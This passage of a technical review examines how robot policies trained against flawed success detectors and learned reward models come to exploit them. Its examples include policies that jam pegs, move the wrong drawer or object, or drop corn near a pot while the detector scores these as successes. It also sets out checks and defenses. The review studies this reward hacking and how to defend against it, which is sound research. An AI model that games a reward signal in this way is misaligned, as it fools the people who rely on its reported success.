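The last row is worse because RECAP penalizes every step. A robot that jams the peg and lets go finishes sooner than one that seats it, so jamming gets the higher advantage. With a threshold of 4, only the jams would get the positive tag. The same could happen with any silent failure that saves time if a strict threshold is chosen to make a slow policy faster.

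To apply Wang and colleagues' method to the same episodes, suppose that one sequence of actions seats, jams or drops the peg, and a second ends the episode. The discount is 0.9 per sequence and λ is 0.5. The reference policy seats the peg 50% of the time, jams it 30% and drops it 20%. With correct labels, Q is 0.9 for seating the peg and 0 for jamming or dropping it.

| Labels | Q for jamming | Policy seats the peg | Policy jams the peg | Policy drops the peg |
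|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 85.8% | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| One jam labeled a success | 0.3 | 80.2% | 14.5% | 5.3% |
| All three jams labeled successes | 0.9 | 60.0% | 36.0% | 4.0% |

In the bottom row, the policy jams the peg more often than before training. Its true success rate still rises from 50% to 60% because it drops fewer pegs. The success rate measured by the detector rises from 80% to 96%.

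The middle row assumes that the critic can't distinguish the mislabeled jam from the other two and so gives all three a value of one third. If it could, their values would be 0, 0 and 1. The quantile at 0.52 would be 0, and the error would not spread back to earlier actions. If most jams had the wrong label, the same quantile would be 1, and that value would spread back to earlier actions.

Correcting the label later may also help one method sooner than the other. Amin and colleagues restart both models from their pre-trained versions in every round, so a corrected label removes the error at the next retraining. Wang and colleagues keep updating the same critic, which would have to unlearn the false value gradually.

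### Slow progress and real danger

Values can mislead even if every outcome label is correct. In the peg example, a value of −16 describes a robot with an even chance of failing within six steps, but it could also describe one that is certain to succeed in 16 steps. RECAP's 201 ranges can represent this difference, but the advantage uses only their average.

The constant C sets how many steps a failure counts as. Suppose an action saves two steps but raises the risk of failure by five percentage points. If C is 20, the added risk counts as one extra step, so the action has an advantage of 1. If C is 100, the added risk counts as five extra steps, and the advantage is −3. A fleet that handles glassware probably needs a larger C than one that folds towels.

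O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) argue in *DistAL* that this kind of reward mainly ranks situations by apparent progress on the task. A weak grasp and a secure one can look equally advanced, although the weak one is much more likely to fail. The failure penalty should eventually separate them, but O'Mahoney and Havoutis consider that signal noisy and indirect.

They replaced the penalty for each step with the distance between the current camera image and the most similar images in the policy's original training data, on the assumption that a robot in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be in trouble. Average success in simulation was 78.4%, compared with 77.2% for a RECAP-style reward. They acknowledge that the new reward can favor staying in familiar situations and penalizes a good recovery that looks unusual, so they kept the large penalty for failed episodes.

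### Thresholds that fix the share of good actions

RECAP uses a threshold to grade actions relative to others in the same task, so a positive tag can mean different things in different tasks. Suppose 40% of actions get the positive tag, but only 20% of episodes succeed. If all episodes are equally long, at least half of the positive tags must belong to failed episodes, even if every action in the successful ones gets one. Some of those tags will be right, since a failed episode can start well, but others may only mark the least bad actions in a hopeless situation.

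With a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, the same rule gives the negative tag to most actions in successful episodes. That can still make the robot faster, and it probably helped with T-shirts. But because the share of positive tags is fixed, a jam falsely labeled as a success can move above the threshold and take a positive tag away from a good action.

### Luck that looks like skill

Suppose a robot can grasp a mug carefully, which works 90% of the time, or hastily, which works 50% of the time. The recordings contain equal numbers of both. With a reward of 1 for success and no penalty for time, the value before the grasp is 0.7. If the advantage is calculated from each episode's actual result, every successful grasp gets an advantage of 0.3, whether it was careful or hasty.

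Out of 100 attempts, 45 careful and 25 hasty ones succeed. A policy that copies the positively tagged actions would be careful in 45 of 70 cases, or 64%. Its success rate would rise from 70% to about 76%. If the advantage instead used the average result of each kind of grasp, careful grasps would get an advantage of 0.2 and hasty ones −0.2. The policy would then always grasp carefully and succeed 90% of the time.

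The same problem affects return-conditioned policies, which are trained with an episode's total reward as an input and then given a high total when they act. Amin and colleagues relate their method to this family.

Looking only 50 steps ahead removes part of the problem. If a hasty grasp leaves the mug hanging by its rim, the value function can reflect the risk that it will fall later, even in an episode where it didn't. But if the risk has passed within those 50 steps, the later prediction already includes the lucky result. RECAP's pre-training formula uses the whole episode, so it lacks this protection. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it gives noisier estimates, though they found it worked well with large amounts of varied data. Shortening the lookahead reduces the effect of luck but makes the estimate depend more on the value function being right. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026),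 which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, uses 25 steps.

### Overestimated values for rare actions

A policy that favors actions with high estimated values will also favor actions whose values the critic has overestimated. Suppose ten possible actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65. Rare actions are the most likely to have large errors, because the critic has been trained on few examples of them. With bootstrapping, the overestimate can then enter the target for the previous action, where favoring high estimates can increase the error again.

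*VLA-Precision* (2026) describes this risk for live training on real robots. If training directly maximizes Q, errors in early estimates can push the policy toward actions with falsely high values. The paper's method instead compares pairs of actions, so an error that raises both values equally matters less.

As safeguards, Wang and colleagues train the critic with the lower of its two predictions and base the target on a quantile over recorded actions instead of the highest value over all possible actions. The adaptive τ also makes uncertain targets more conservative. After training on stored data, the average score was 0.88 with the adaptive τ and 0.84 with a constant τ, although the constant τ did slightly better on three of the eight tasks.

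These safeguards address uncertain estimates, so they probably do little against a consistent detector error. If the detector labels every jam a success, both of the critic's predictions will be high, and the distribution of values will be narrow. The software will treat the narrow distribution as a sign of low uncertainty and use a higher τ.

RECAP's value function trains on actual returns, so errors don't build up through bootstrapping. Its predictions can still be out of date, because it learns from demonstrations and all earlier policies as well as the current one. If an old policy dropped half the mugs it picked up by the rim, the predicted value of a rim grasp may stay low after the new policy has learned to hold on.

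### When the value function memorizes its data

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found another problem when they trained a small robot arm to move a chess king between named squares. Their large value function memorized the episodes it was supposed to grade. If the model predicts each episode's actual return G exactly, the advantage becomes

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + G_{t+N} − G_t = 0,

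because the return now is the sum of the next N rewards and the return after them. Every action then looks exactly as good as expected. In practice the predictions are slightly off, and the tags depend on those small errors.

Kripner and Straka switched to a smaller model, trained it on a single pass through the data and checked it on episodes left out of training. They also tried cross-fitting, which splits the episodes in half and grades each half with a value function trained on the other. This way, no value function can have memorized the returns of the episodes it grades. Cross-fitting doesn't remove a consistent labeling error, since both halves contain it. Amin and colleagues reduce memorization by also training their value function on images and text from the web.

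### What other teams found with RECAP

Other teams have had mixed results with their own versions of RECAP.

| Work | Test | Imitation or starting policy | RECAP-style training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eight real tasks | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| O'Mahoney and Havoutis | Eight simulated test conditions | 75.1% | 77.2% |
| Kripner and Straka | Simulated chess moves, 1,000 trials per policy | Baseline | No measurable improvement |

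The averages combine very different results. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, RECAP raised the tea-making score from 0.64 to 0.84, but the shoe-packing score stayed at 0.70. In the tests by O'Mahoney and Havoutis, success rose from 41.5% to 61.9% in the trials with a changed camera, but fell from 77.8% to 64.0% in the trials with a different object layout.

In the chess experiments, Kripner and Straka trained one policy on 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 of its own attempts, and another on 10,000 of each. Neither did measurably better than plain imitation. Learned advantages also did no better than tagging every moment of a success as positive and every moment of a failure as negative. The simulator graded every episode, so false successes can't explain these results.

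Their version left out two parts of RECAP, the advantage tags during pre-training and the human corrections. An automatic coach that took over before failures brought no consistent gain either. The task may also be too short to benefit much from a value function, since human demonstrations on the real arm took about seven seconds each, compared with several minutes for the tasks in the original study. The result shows that correct outcome labels don't guarantee an improvement, but with only one task and one training run per policy, it can't establish that RECAP fails in general.

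*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) tested tagging whole episodes by quality. Tagging raised average success over plain imitation by a relative 1% for π0.5, 8% for X-VLA and 74% for SmolVLA. With X-VLA, filtering out poor data worked better than tagging in all four matched comparisons, so the best way to use a quality label depends on the policy as well as the label.

Some comparisons with RECAP come from papers proposing competing methods. *ALOE* (2026) includes a phone-assembly example in which RECAP-style advantages credit the robot for closing its gripper on nothing, but one example can't show how common this error is. No official RECAP code was available when *RePO-VLA* (2026) was submitted, and the paper later adapted a reproduction from the open-source project RLinf. *RePO-VLA* used data from ordinary attempts for RECAP and data from deliberately caused slips and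 displaced objects for its own method. It cautions that neither method is clearly better.

RLinf's version also guided *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which trains the value function on all episodes but the policy only on successful ones. The policy therefore never trains on positive tags in correctly labeled failures, but it still trains on failures mislabeled as successes, as in filtered imitation.

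### Checking the values before training on them

A round of RECAP training averaged about 200 hours on an H100 GPU, so it makes sense to check the values first. The most basic check compares predicted values with actual returns on episodes left out of training. It is better to leave out whole episodes than individual frames, because neighboring frames are so similar that a model could memorize an episode from some of them and then do well on the rest. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* holds out 15% of its data to validate the value function.

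People should label the outcomes of these episodes. In the peg example with all three jams mislabeled, the model predicts −3 for a jammed peg. The return is also −3 under the detector's label, so the prediction looks perfect, but it is −23 under a person's label, which reveals the error. The team can group the gaps between prediction and return by task and type of failure, since a good average could hide a large gap for one type of failure.

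Plotting the value over time shows where in an episode the model detects a problem. Amin and colleagues show the value falling when an arm crumples a folded shirt and when a robot tips over a water filter in a refrigerator. Wang and colleagues show it rising through a successful tea-making episode and staying lower in a failed one. All of these failures are visible, so the curves don't show how the value changes during silent ones. To check this, a team can plot the value for a few dozen silent failures that people have confirmed, such as pegs that stopped short, next to successes. If both sets of curves rise in the same way, the value function has probably learned the detector's mistake.

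The curves can start out alike and separate later. O'Mahoney and Havoutis tested how well their image distance ranked failures above successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 for whole episodes but only 0.67 for single moments, partly because the early part of a failed attempt often looks normal. For one failure that is hard to see, a pen lid slipping after a correct grasp, the single-moment score was 0.56.

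The share of positive tags inside failed episodes is also useful. Suppose 60% of episodes succeed, all episodes are equally long, and 40% of all actions get a positive tag. If 55% of the actions in successes are positive, then 17.5% of those in failures must be. The team can also calculate this share for each type of failure. If 50% of the actions in confirmed jams are tagged positive, but only 5% of those in drops, training will reward jams. The comparison is clearer when it counts only the last few seconds before the failure, because actions at the start of a failed episode may deserve their positive tags.

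After training, the team can test whether the policy uses the tag by running it with the positive tag, the negative tag and no tag. Kripner and Straka measured success rates of 30%, 24% and 26%, respectively, so their policy had learned to use the tag, even though it performed no better than plain imitation. If all three rates are the same, the policy is probably ignoring the tag, or the tags carry no useful information. People should judge these trials as well, because if the policy learned to jam pegs from a detector that labelled jams as successes, the same detector would score those trials as successes too.

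## Testing whether training will exploit the detector

Training exploits a detector when it makes the policy more likely to produce failures that the detector scores highly, as with the jammed pegs. Wan and colleagues found three ways of validating a detector in the literature: comparing its labels with people's, measuring the performance of the policy trained with it, and searching for behavior it scores wrongly. Agreement with people is the easiest to measure, but a detector can agree with them on most episodes and still reward the wrong behavior once training starts.

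### Robots that learned to fool a classifier

A goal classifier estimates from an image the probability that a task is done. Researchers have used that estimate directly as a reward. A user supplies images of the task finished and unfinished, the classifier learns to tell them apart, and the robot practices to raise the estimate.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain that as the robot practices, it reaches situations unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the classifier wrongly scores some of them as successes. To rule this out in advance, the user would need examples of failure from every situation the robot could reach. They tested such a classifier on a real arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The trained robot failed all ten trials of each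 task.

A year earlier, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, had proposed a remedy called VICE, which uses the policy's own states as examples of failure:

1. The user supplies examples of success.
2. The robot runs the current policy, and the software stores the states it reaches.
3. The classifier learns to distinguish the user's examples from the policy's states.
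4. The policy trains to raise the new score, and the process repeats from step 2.

Suppose a state makes up a fraction a of the user's success examples and a fraction b of the policy's states, which are labeled as negatives. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of examples and policy states, its best output for that state is a / (a + b). A state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success doesn't appear among the examples, so a is 0 and the state's score falls toward 0 once the policy starts visiting it. A real success keeps a positive score because it appears among the examples, even though the policy's own successes are labeled as negatives.

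In simulation, Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from a random policy. A four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 meters away. With one form of the reward, the robot's average final distance from the goal was 2.71 with the fixed classifier and 0.64 with VICE.

VICE needed many examples of success, including 10,000 for a simulated pushing task. Singh and colleagues reduced the number to 80 per task on the real arm by also asking a person for labels. At fixed intervals, the software picked the highest-scoring state since the last question and asked whether it was a success. They found this more effective than asking about states where the classifier was least certain. A state must score high to be mistaken for a success, and training already pushes the policy toward high-scoring states.

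| Real-robot task | Fixed classifier | Policy's states as negatives | Human answers | Both | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 25 |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 75 |

Each result comes from ten trials, so the middle columns are rough estimates, but the combination worked on every task and the fixed classifier worked on none. Each task took 1.5 to 4 hours of robot time.

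Neither remedy helps if success and failure look the same on camera, as when a jammed peg looks seated. VICE also relies on retraining the classifier as the policy changes, but teams often leave large pretrained reward models fixed.

### A reward model that rewarded the wrong object

*Robometer* reports a case of this with a fixed reward model on a real arm. The robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table, and its VLA initially succeeded in 20% of attempts. The team then ran reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, in two versions. One used RoboReward for both rewards and success detection, and the other used Robometer for both.

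RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had moved something other than the bowl. Of the 51 successes it reported during training, 45 were false. Robometer reported 18, all real. The final success rate was 55% with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer.

The policy trained with RoboReward still improved a lot, even though 88% of the reported successes were false. A team that looked only at the improvement could easily have missed the false successes. They also wasted robot time, because each one ended the episode before the robot had moved the bowl.

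In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. It often dropped the corn near the pot. RoboReward often gave this the top score, so the software moved on to the lid. The success rate stayed at 20% when training with RoboReward, compared with 70% with Robometer. The policy trained with RoboReward often dropped the corn in other parts of the dish rack. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, and Robometer's own developers ran the comparison.

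Robometer's training data includes recordings paired with the instruction for a different task and given a progress score of zero. Without these examples, its score for ranking attempts by quality fell from 0.64 to 0.56, on a scale from −1 to 1. The examples seem to help, but they didn't prevent Robometer from making the same kind of mistake in a later test.

### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

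*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies against fixed reward models and used the simulator to measure what the robots actually did. The reward models saw only camera images and the instruction.

In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An episode succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimeters open. A failed episode counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimeters further. In a second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby.

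Luo and colleagues trained diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Each training run had 40 iterations of 126 episodes, and the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the episode. As a control, they repeated the training with a true reward, the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then tested the initial and final policies from the same 512 starting conditions.

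The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows how many percentage points each rate changed.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

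Training with Robometer raised success from about 17% to 27%, but wrong-object failures also increased in all five runs, which can't be seen from the success rate alone. In the control, the policy learned the task with little or no increase in these failures. The difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 9.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.8 points either way. Among all episodes, including successes, the share in which the robot opened the upper drawer by more than 20 additional millimeters rose by 5.0 points in the control and 15.7 points with Robometer.

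The developers' recipe ends an episode once the probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer episodes, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

Most of the new wrong-object failures had been failures of other kinds before training. Luo and colleagues checked this with a second starting policy, which already had some training against learned rewards. They compared 2,560 pairs of episodes, each with one episode from before training with Robometer and one from after. In 302 pairs, an ordinary failure became a success, and in 189 it became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

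The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training. They ran 120 trials with the initial policy and 120 for each reward, divided among three training runs.

| Policy on the real robot | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

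The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its exact size is uncertain. However, each Robometer run had more wrong-object failures than any control run.

### Why overall accuracy hid the problem

Before training, Robometer usually scored this policy's successes above its failures, but it did barely better than guessing on wrong-object failures. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.850 overall and 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

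The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the initial policy's 424 failures, 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures. The other 352 mostly made little progress, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The two parts combine as

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. With the second starting policy, Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 for that comparison and 0.813 overall.

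Luo and colleagues also rescored stored episodes with a different instruction. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those in which it had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer therefore used the instruction to identify the type of task, but not which drawer the robot should open. RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

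This may explain why Robometer's training on mismatched instructions wasn't enough. A video of a robot wiping a table is an easy negative example for the instruction "open the middle drawer". Luo and colleagues recommend harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene, but they didn't train a reward model on them.

### Which outcomes training will favor

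Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The objective is then

average reward − β × Σ p log(p / p₀).

Here p₀ is an episode's probability under the initial policy and p is its probability under the new one. The sum, called the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one episode to another can't improve the objective, so r − β log(p / p₀) must be the same for every episode, where r is its reward. Rearranging gives

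p ∝ p₀ × exp(r / β).

Adding up all episodes with the same outcome gives the rule for how common that outcome becomes:

new share = initial share × (average of exp(r / β) for that outcome) / (average of exp(r / β) for all episodes).

In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The average over all episodes was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. With β set to 0.5, the rule gives these results:

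| Outcome | Initial share | Average score | exp(score / 0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Success and wrong-object failures both grow, as they did in the experiment. This calculation is only an illustration, because β is arbitrary and the spread of scores within each outcome is ignored. Luo and colleagues did a fuller calculation with the scores of all 512 initial episodes, choosing β to match the increase in reward from training. Their calculation gave increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2, averaged over eight training runs. It can't be exact, because training may also create behavior that the initial policy never showed.

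When training changes the policy only a little, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all episodes. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 against an overall average of 0.32, so they became more common even though successes scored slightly higher.

Stronger training makes the highest scores matter more. With the second starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher on average (0.70) than successes (0.63). The same simplified calculation gives the following shares as the penalty gets weaker.

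| Penalty β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

Success rises at first because training replaces many low-scoring failures. Once those are gone, training shifts toward whichever remaining outcome scores higher. Luo and colleagues saw success collapse this way in a simpler version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs for the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

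A similar rule holds for filtered imitation. The filter multiplies each outcome's share of the data by the ratio of its pass rate to the overall pass rate. In the shirt-folding example, 65% of all episodes pass and 10% are collar-down folds. If 80% of the collar-down folds pass, their share rises to 10% × 0.80 / 0.65 = 12.3%. With random noise, only 20% of them pass, and their share falls to 3.1%.

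### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that a team can run before it starts training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with.

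In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of episode. In the stacking task, the initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a stack with the wrong cube could replace a stack with the right one.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from one position. Luo and colleagues predicted that training with Robometer would increase wrong-object stacks with the decoy cube in that position, and these rose from 20% to 69%. After the team swapped the two cubes, training reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero.

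The result of this check depends on the comparison group. After the swap, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52 on average, correct stacks 0.73 and all episodes 0.34. A team that compared wrong-object stacks with all episodes would have flagged the reward model, although training with it was safe. The check requires knowing which outcomes the policy trades off against each other, which may be hard to work out for a more complicated task.

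The check was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, predicting an increase in five and no increase in four. They made seven of the predictions before training. This is encouraging, but five of the studies used the drawer task, and four of those five started from the same policy.

The check used between 120 and 512 episodes per study, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can label the outcomes automatically. On a real robot, people would have to watch the videos, which is practical for a few hundred episodes. When Luo and colleagues scored the 120 real trials of the initial policy with Robometer, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check would have flagged Robometer on real images too.

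The evidence covers only two tasks, and only the drawer task was tested on a real robot. Each policy had learned a single task, so nobody has shown that the check works for a VLA that follows many instructions. The check would also need more labeling there. At 512 labeled episodes per task, a fleet with 100 tasks would need 51,200.

The check can find only failures that someone has thought to name. Suppose the people labeling shirt episodes group collar-down folds with dropped and half-folded shirts. The detector passes 20% of that group and 65% of all episodes, so the check does not flag the group. If they label collar-down folds separately, the detector's pass rate for those folds is 80%, clearly above the 65% average.

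### Putting the other objects back

If the check flags a reward model, a team that trains in simulation can change the images the model scores. After each episode, Luo and colleagues restored the simulator to each of the eight moments that Robometer scores. They moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its initial position, then rendered new images for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer where it started.

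This reduced the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The overall average was 0.27, so the check no longer flagged the reward. Training with the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training with the simulator's measurement. On the real robot, these policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

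Putting the objects back eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82% in the stacking placement where Robometer had caused trouble. Re-rendering the images without moving anything didn't help.

Luo and colleagues tried a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimeter. But in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful drawer episodes, another drawer had moved that far. Training with this rule reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

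Re-rendering needs a simulator that tracks the position of every object, so a fleet that trains on real recordings can't use it directly. It also hides damage to other objects. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the right drawer, the new images show the glass standing, so the reward model can't penalize the accident. A separate collision check would have to detect such accidents.

### Why a small average error isn't enough

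*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, gives a more general result. A reward model can have a low error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy earns much less true reward than the best possible policy. This can happen because the error is averaged over the behavior in the data, and training the policy changes its behavior.

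Suppose half of a policy's episodes succeed and the detector gives them a score of 0.95. Almost all the rest fail and get 0.05. One episode in 1,000 shows a strange behavior that fails but gets 0.99. If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average error is only about 0.05. But a policy that fully maximizes the score would always choose the strange behavior and never succeed.

A penalty for leaving the initial policy can delay this. Under the exponential rule, the strange behavior makes up 0.4% of episodes when β is 0.05 and 86% when β is 0.005. A strong penalty therefore protects against rare behavior, but much less against wrong-object failures that already make up 14% of episodes.

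The check before training could miss such a case. If the behavior occurs once in 1,000 episodes, a sample of 512 has a 60% chance of containing none. The policy may still find the behavior during training, because it makes ten times as many attempts over 40 iterations.

### Which other defenses have evidence behind them

Stopping training early is the easiest defense, but it did little in the drawer task. With the second starting policy, the first 10 iterations raised success by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. After all 40 iterations, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points. Stopping early would have avoided some wrong-object failures but lost most of the improvement in success. Early stopping works better if success rises first and falls later, as long as the team measures true success and not the detector's score.

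More conservative training has the same weakness. Policies trained with better rewards moved slightly further from the initial policy than those trained with Robometer, but wrong-object failures did not increase, so the distance itself was not the problem.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that the team can make training more conservative where the models disagree. Luo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Coste and colleagues in support of this idea but didn't test an ensemble. Their results suggest that its usefulness would depend heavily on which models the team combined. In the drawer task, Robometer scored wrong-object failures at 0.61, compared with its overall average of 0.32, and RoboReward-8B scored them at 0.95, compared with 0.79. Averaging the two models gives 0.78 for wrong-object failures and about 0.56 overall, so the check would still flag the combined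 reward.

Comparing scores for two instructions also failed. Luo and colleagues subtracted Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer", which should have lowered the reward for opening the wrong drawer. But the difference ranked successes above wrong-object failures only 19% of the time, much worse than guessing.

A small classifier trained on true outcomes worked much better. Luo and colleagues trained it on 384 drawer episodes that the simulator had labeled, including episodes from policies already trained against learned rewards. It gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Used as the reward with the second starting policy, it raised success by 15.8 points and reduced wrong-object failures by 1.2 points. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave no further benefit.

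This is probably the most practical defense for a fleet without a suitable simulator, since people could label 384 episodes by hand. It needs new labels for each task, and the evidence comes from a simulator that labeled every outcome correctly. A fleet could also adapt the questions that Singh and colleagues asked by having a person review the episodes that the detector scores highest during training, including any behavior that appeared after the team's first check. If the detector gives only a yes or no, the person could review a random sample of the episodes that passed.

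## How much label error the learner can bear

A policy can improve despite wrong labels. In the bowl task, training with RoboReward helped even though most of the reported successes were false. The damage depends partly on how many labels are wrong and partly on whether the errors change which action gets the higher average label.

### When the better action still wins

Suppose a robot can grasp a part in two ways. Grasp A succeeds 60% of the time and grasp B 30%. Let e be the detector's false-positive rate and m its miss rate (one minus its sensitivity). If an action truly succeeds with probability p, its average label is

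p(1 − m) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − e − m)p.

With the running example's values of e = 0.20 and m = 0.05, A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.425. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.225, but A still has the higher average. Random noise multiplies every such gap by 1 − e − m, so it can't reverse the order of two actions as long as this factor is above zero. At zero the labels carry no information, and below zero the worse action gets the higher average. The factor is the same r − f that helps a team choose a detector's threshold, and statisticians call it Youden's index, or J.

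This argument requires e to be the same for both grasps. Suppose instead that B's failures look like successes on camera and pass 80% of the time, while A's failures pass only 5% of the time:

A: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

B: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845

B now looks much better. The ranking reverses when the weaker action gains more from false successes than it loses from having fewer real ones. With these numbers, that happens when more than about 44% of B's failures are labeled as successes.

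As with the collar-down shirts, the overall false-positive rate can hide this. If 700 attempts use A and 100 use B, the detector labels 70 of the 350 failures as successes, the same 20% rate as in the random case.

The difference grows over several rounds of filtered imitation. Suppose the first policy uses both grasps equally often and has a true success rate of 45%, and each new policy copies the mix of grasps among the attempts that passed.

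| Labels | Share of grasp A after five rounds | True success rate | Success rate the detector measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 97% | 59% | 59% |
| Random errors | 89% | 57% | 63% |
| Systematic errors | 14% | 34% | 81% |

The policy needs about 1.6 times as many rounds to reach the same mix with random label errors as with correct labels. If the errors are systematic, more rounds make the policy worse.

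### What random noise costs

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a learner changes over time when its rewards contain random errors. They studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a language model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. If b is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

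db/dt = −η × J × b²(1 − b)² / σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. The size of J affects only the speed. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect labels but ends in the same place.

To test this, they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python code and added errors to its rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Like the formula for the two grasps, the equation assumes every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, so it doesn't account for systematic errors. Even a positive J can't help a policy that never succeeds, because there is no successful behavior to reinforce.

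Missed successes also slow learning late in training. If the detector never misses a success, a nearly perfect policy gets almost identical rewards, so σ becomes very small, and dividing rewards by σ gives the few remaining failures more weight. Missed successes keep σ large, so the failures don't get this extra weight. The share of wrong answers then eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time. A fleet trying to improve from 95% to 99% success could have the same problem if its training method scales rewards this way.

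The equation also assumes unlimited attempts, which robots don't have. The number of attempts needed to tell two actions apart grows roughly with 1/J². In the example with grasps A and B, random errors raise that number by a factor of about 1.9. For the detector that Guo and colleagues tested, the factor would be roughly 18 with direct answers and 8 with the stricter threshold. Both figures are very uncertain because the sample was small, but they suggest that purely random noise can require more attempts than a robot can make, even when J is well above zero.

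### Removing poor demonstrations

In imitation learning, most of the evidence comes from demonstrations of mixed quality. RoboMimic, an older simulated benchmark, includes demonstrations from several people along with labels for how good each one is. Three more recent methods try to find the demonstrations worth keeping:

- DemInf uses mutual information to favor demonstrations that are varied but still predictable. It doesn't need to run the policy.
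- Demo-SCORE trains classifiers to distinguish situations in the policy's successful runs from those in its failed runs. It keeps demonstrations that look more like the successful ones.
- CUPID estimates how much each demonstration helped or hurt the policy.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, compared all three. Their own method works as follows:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
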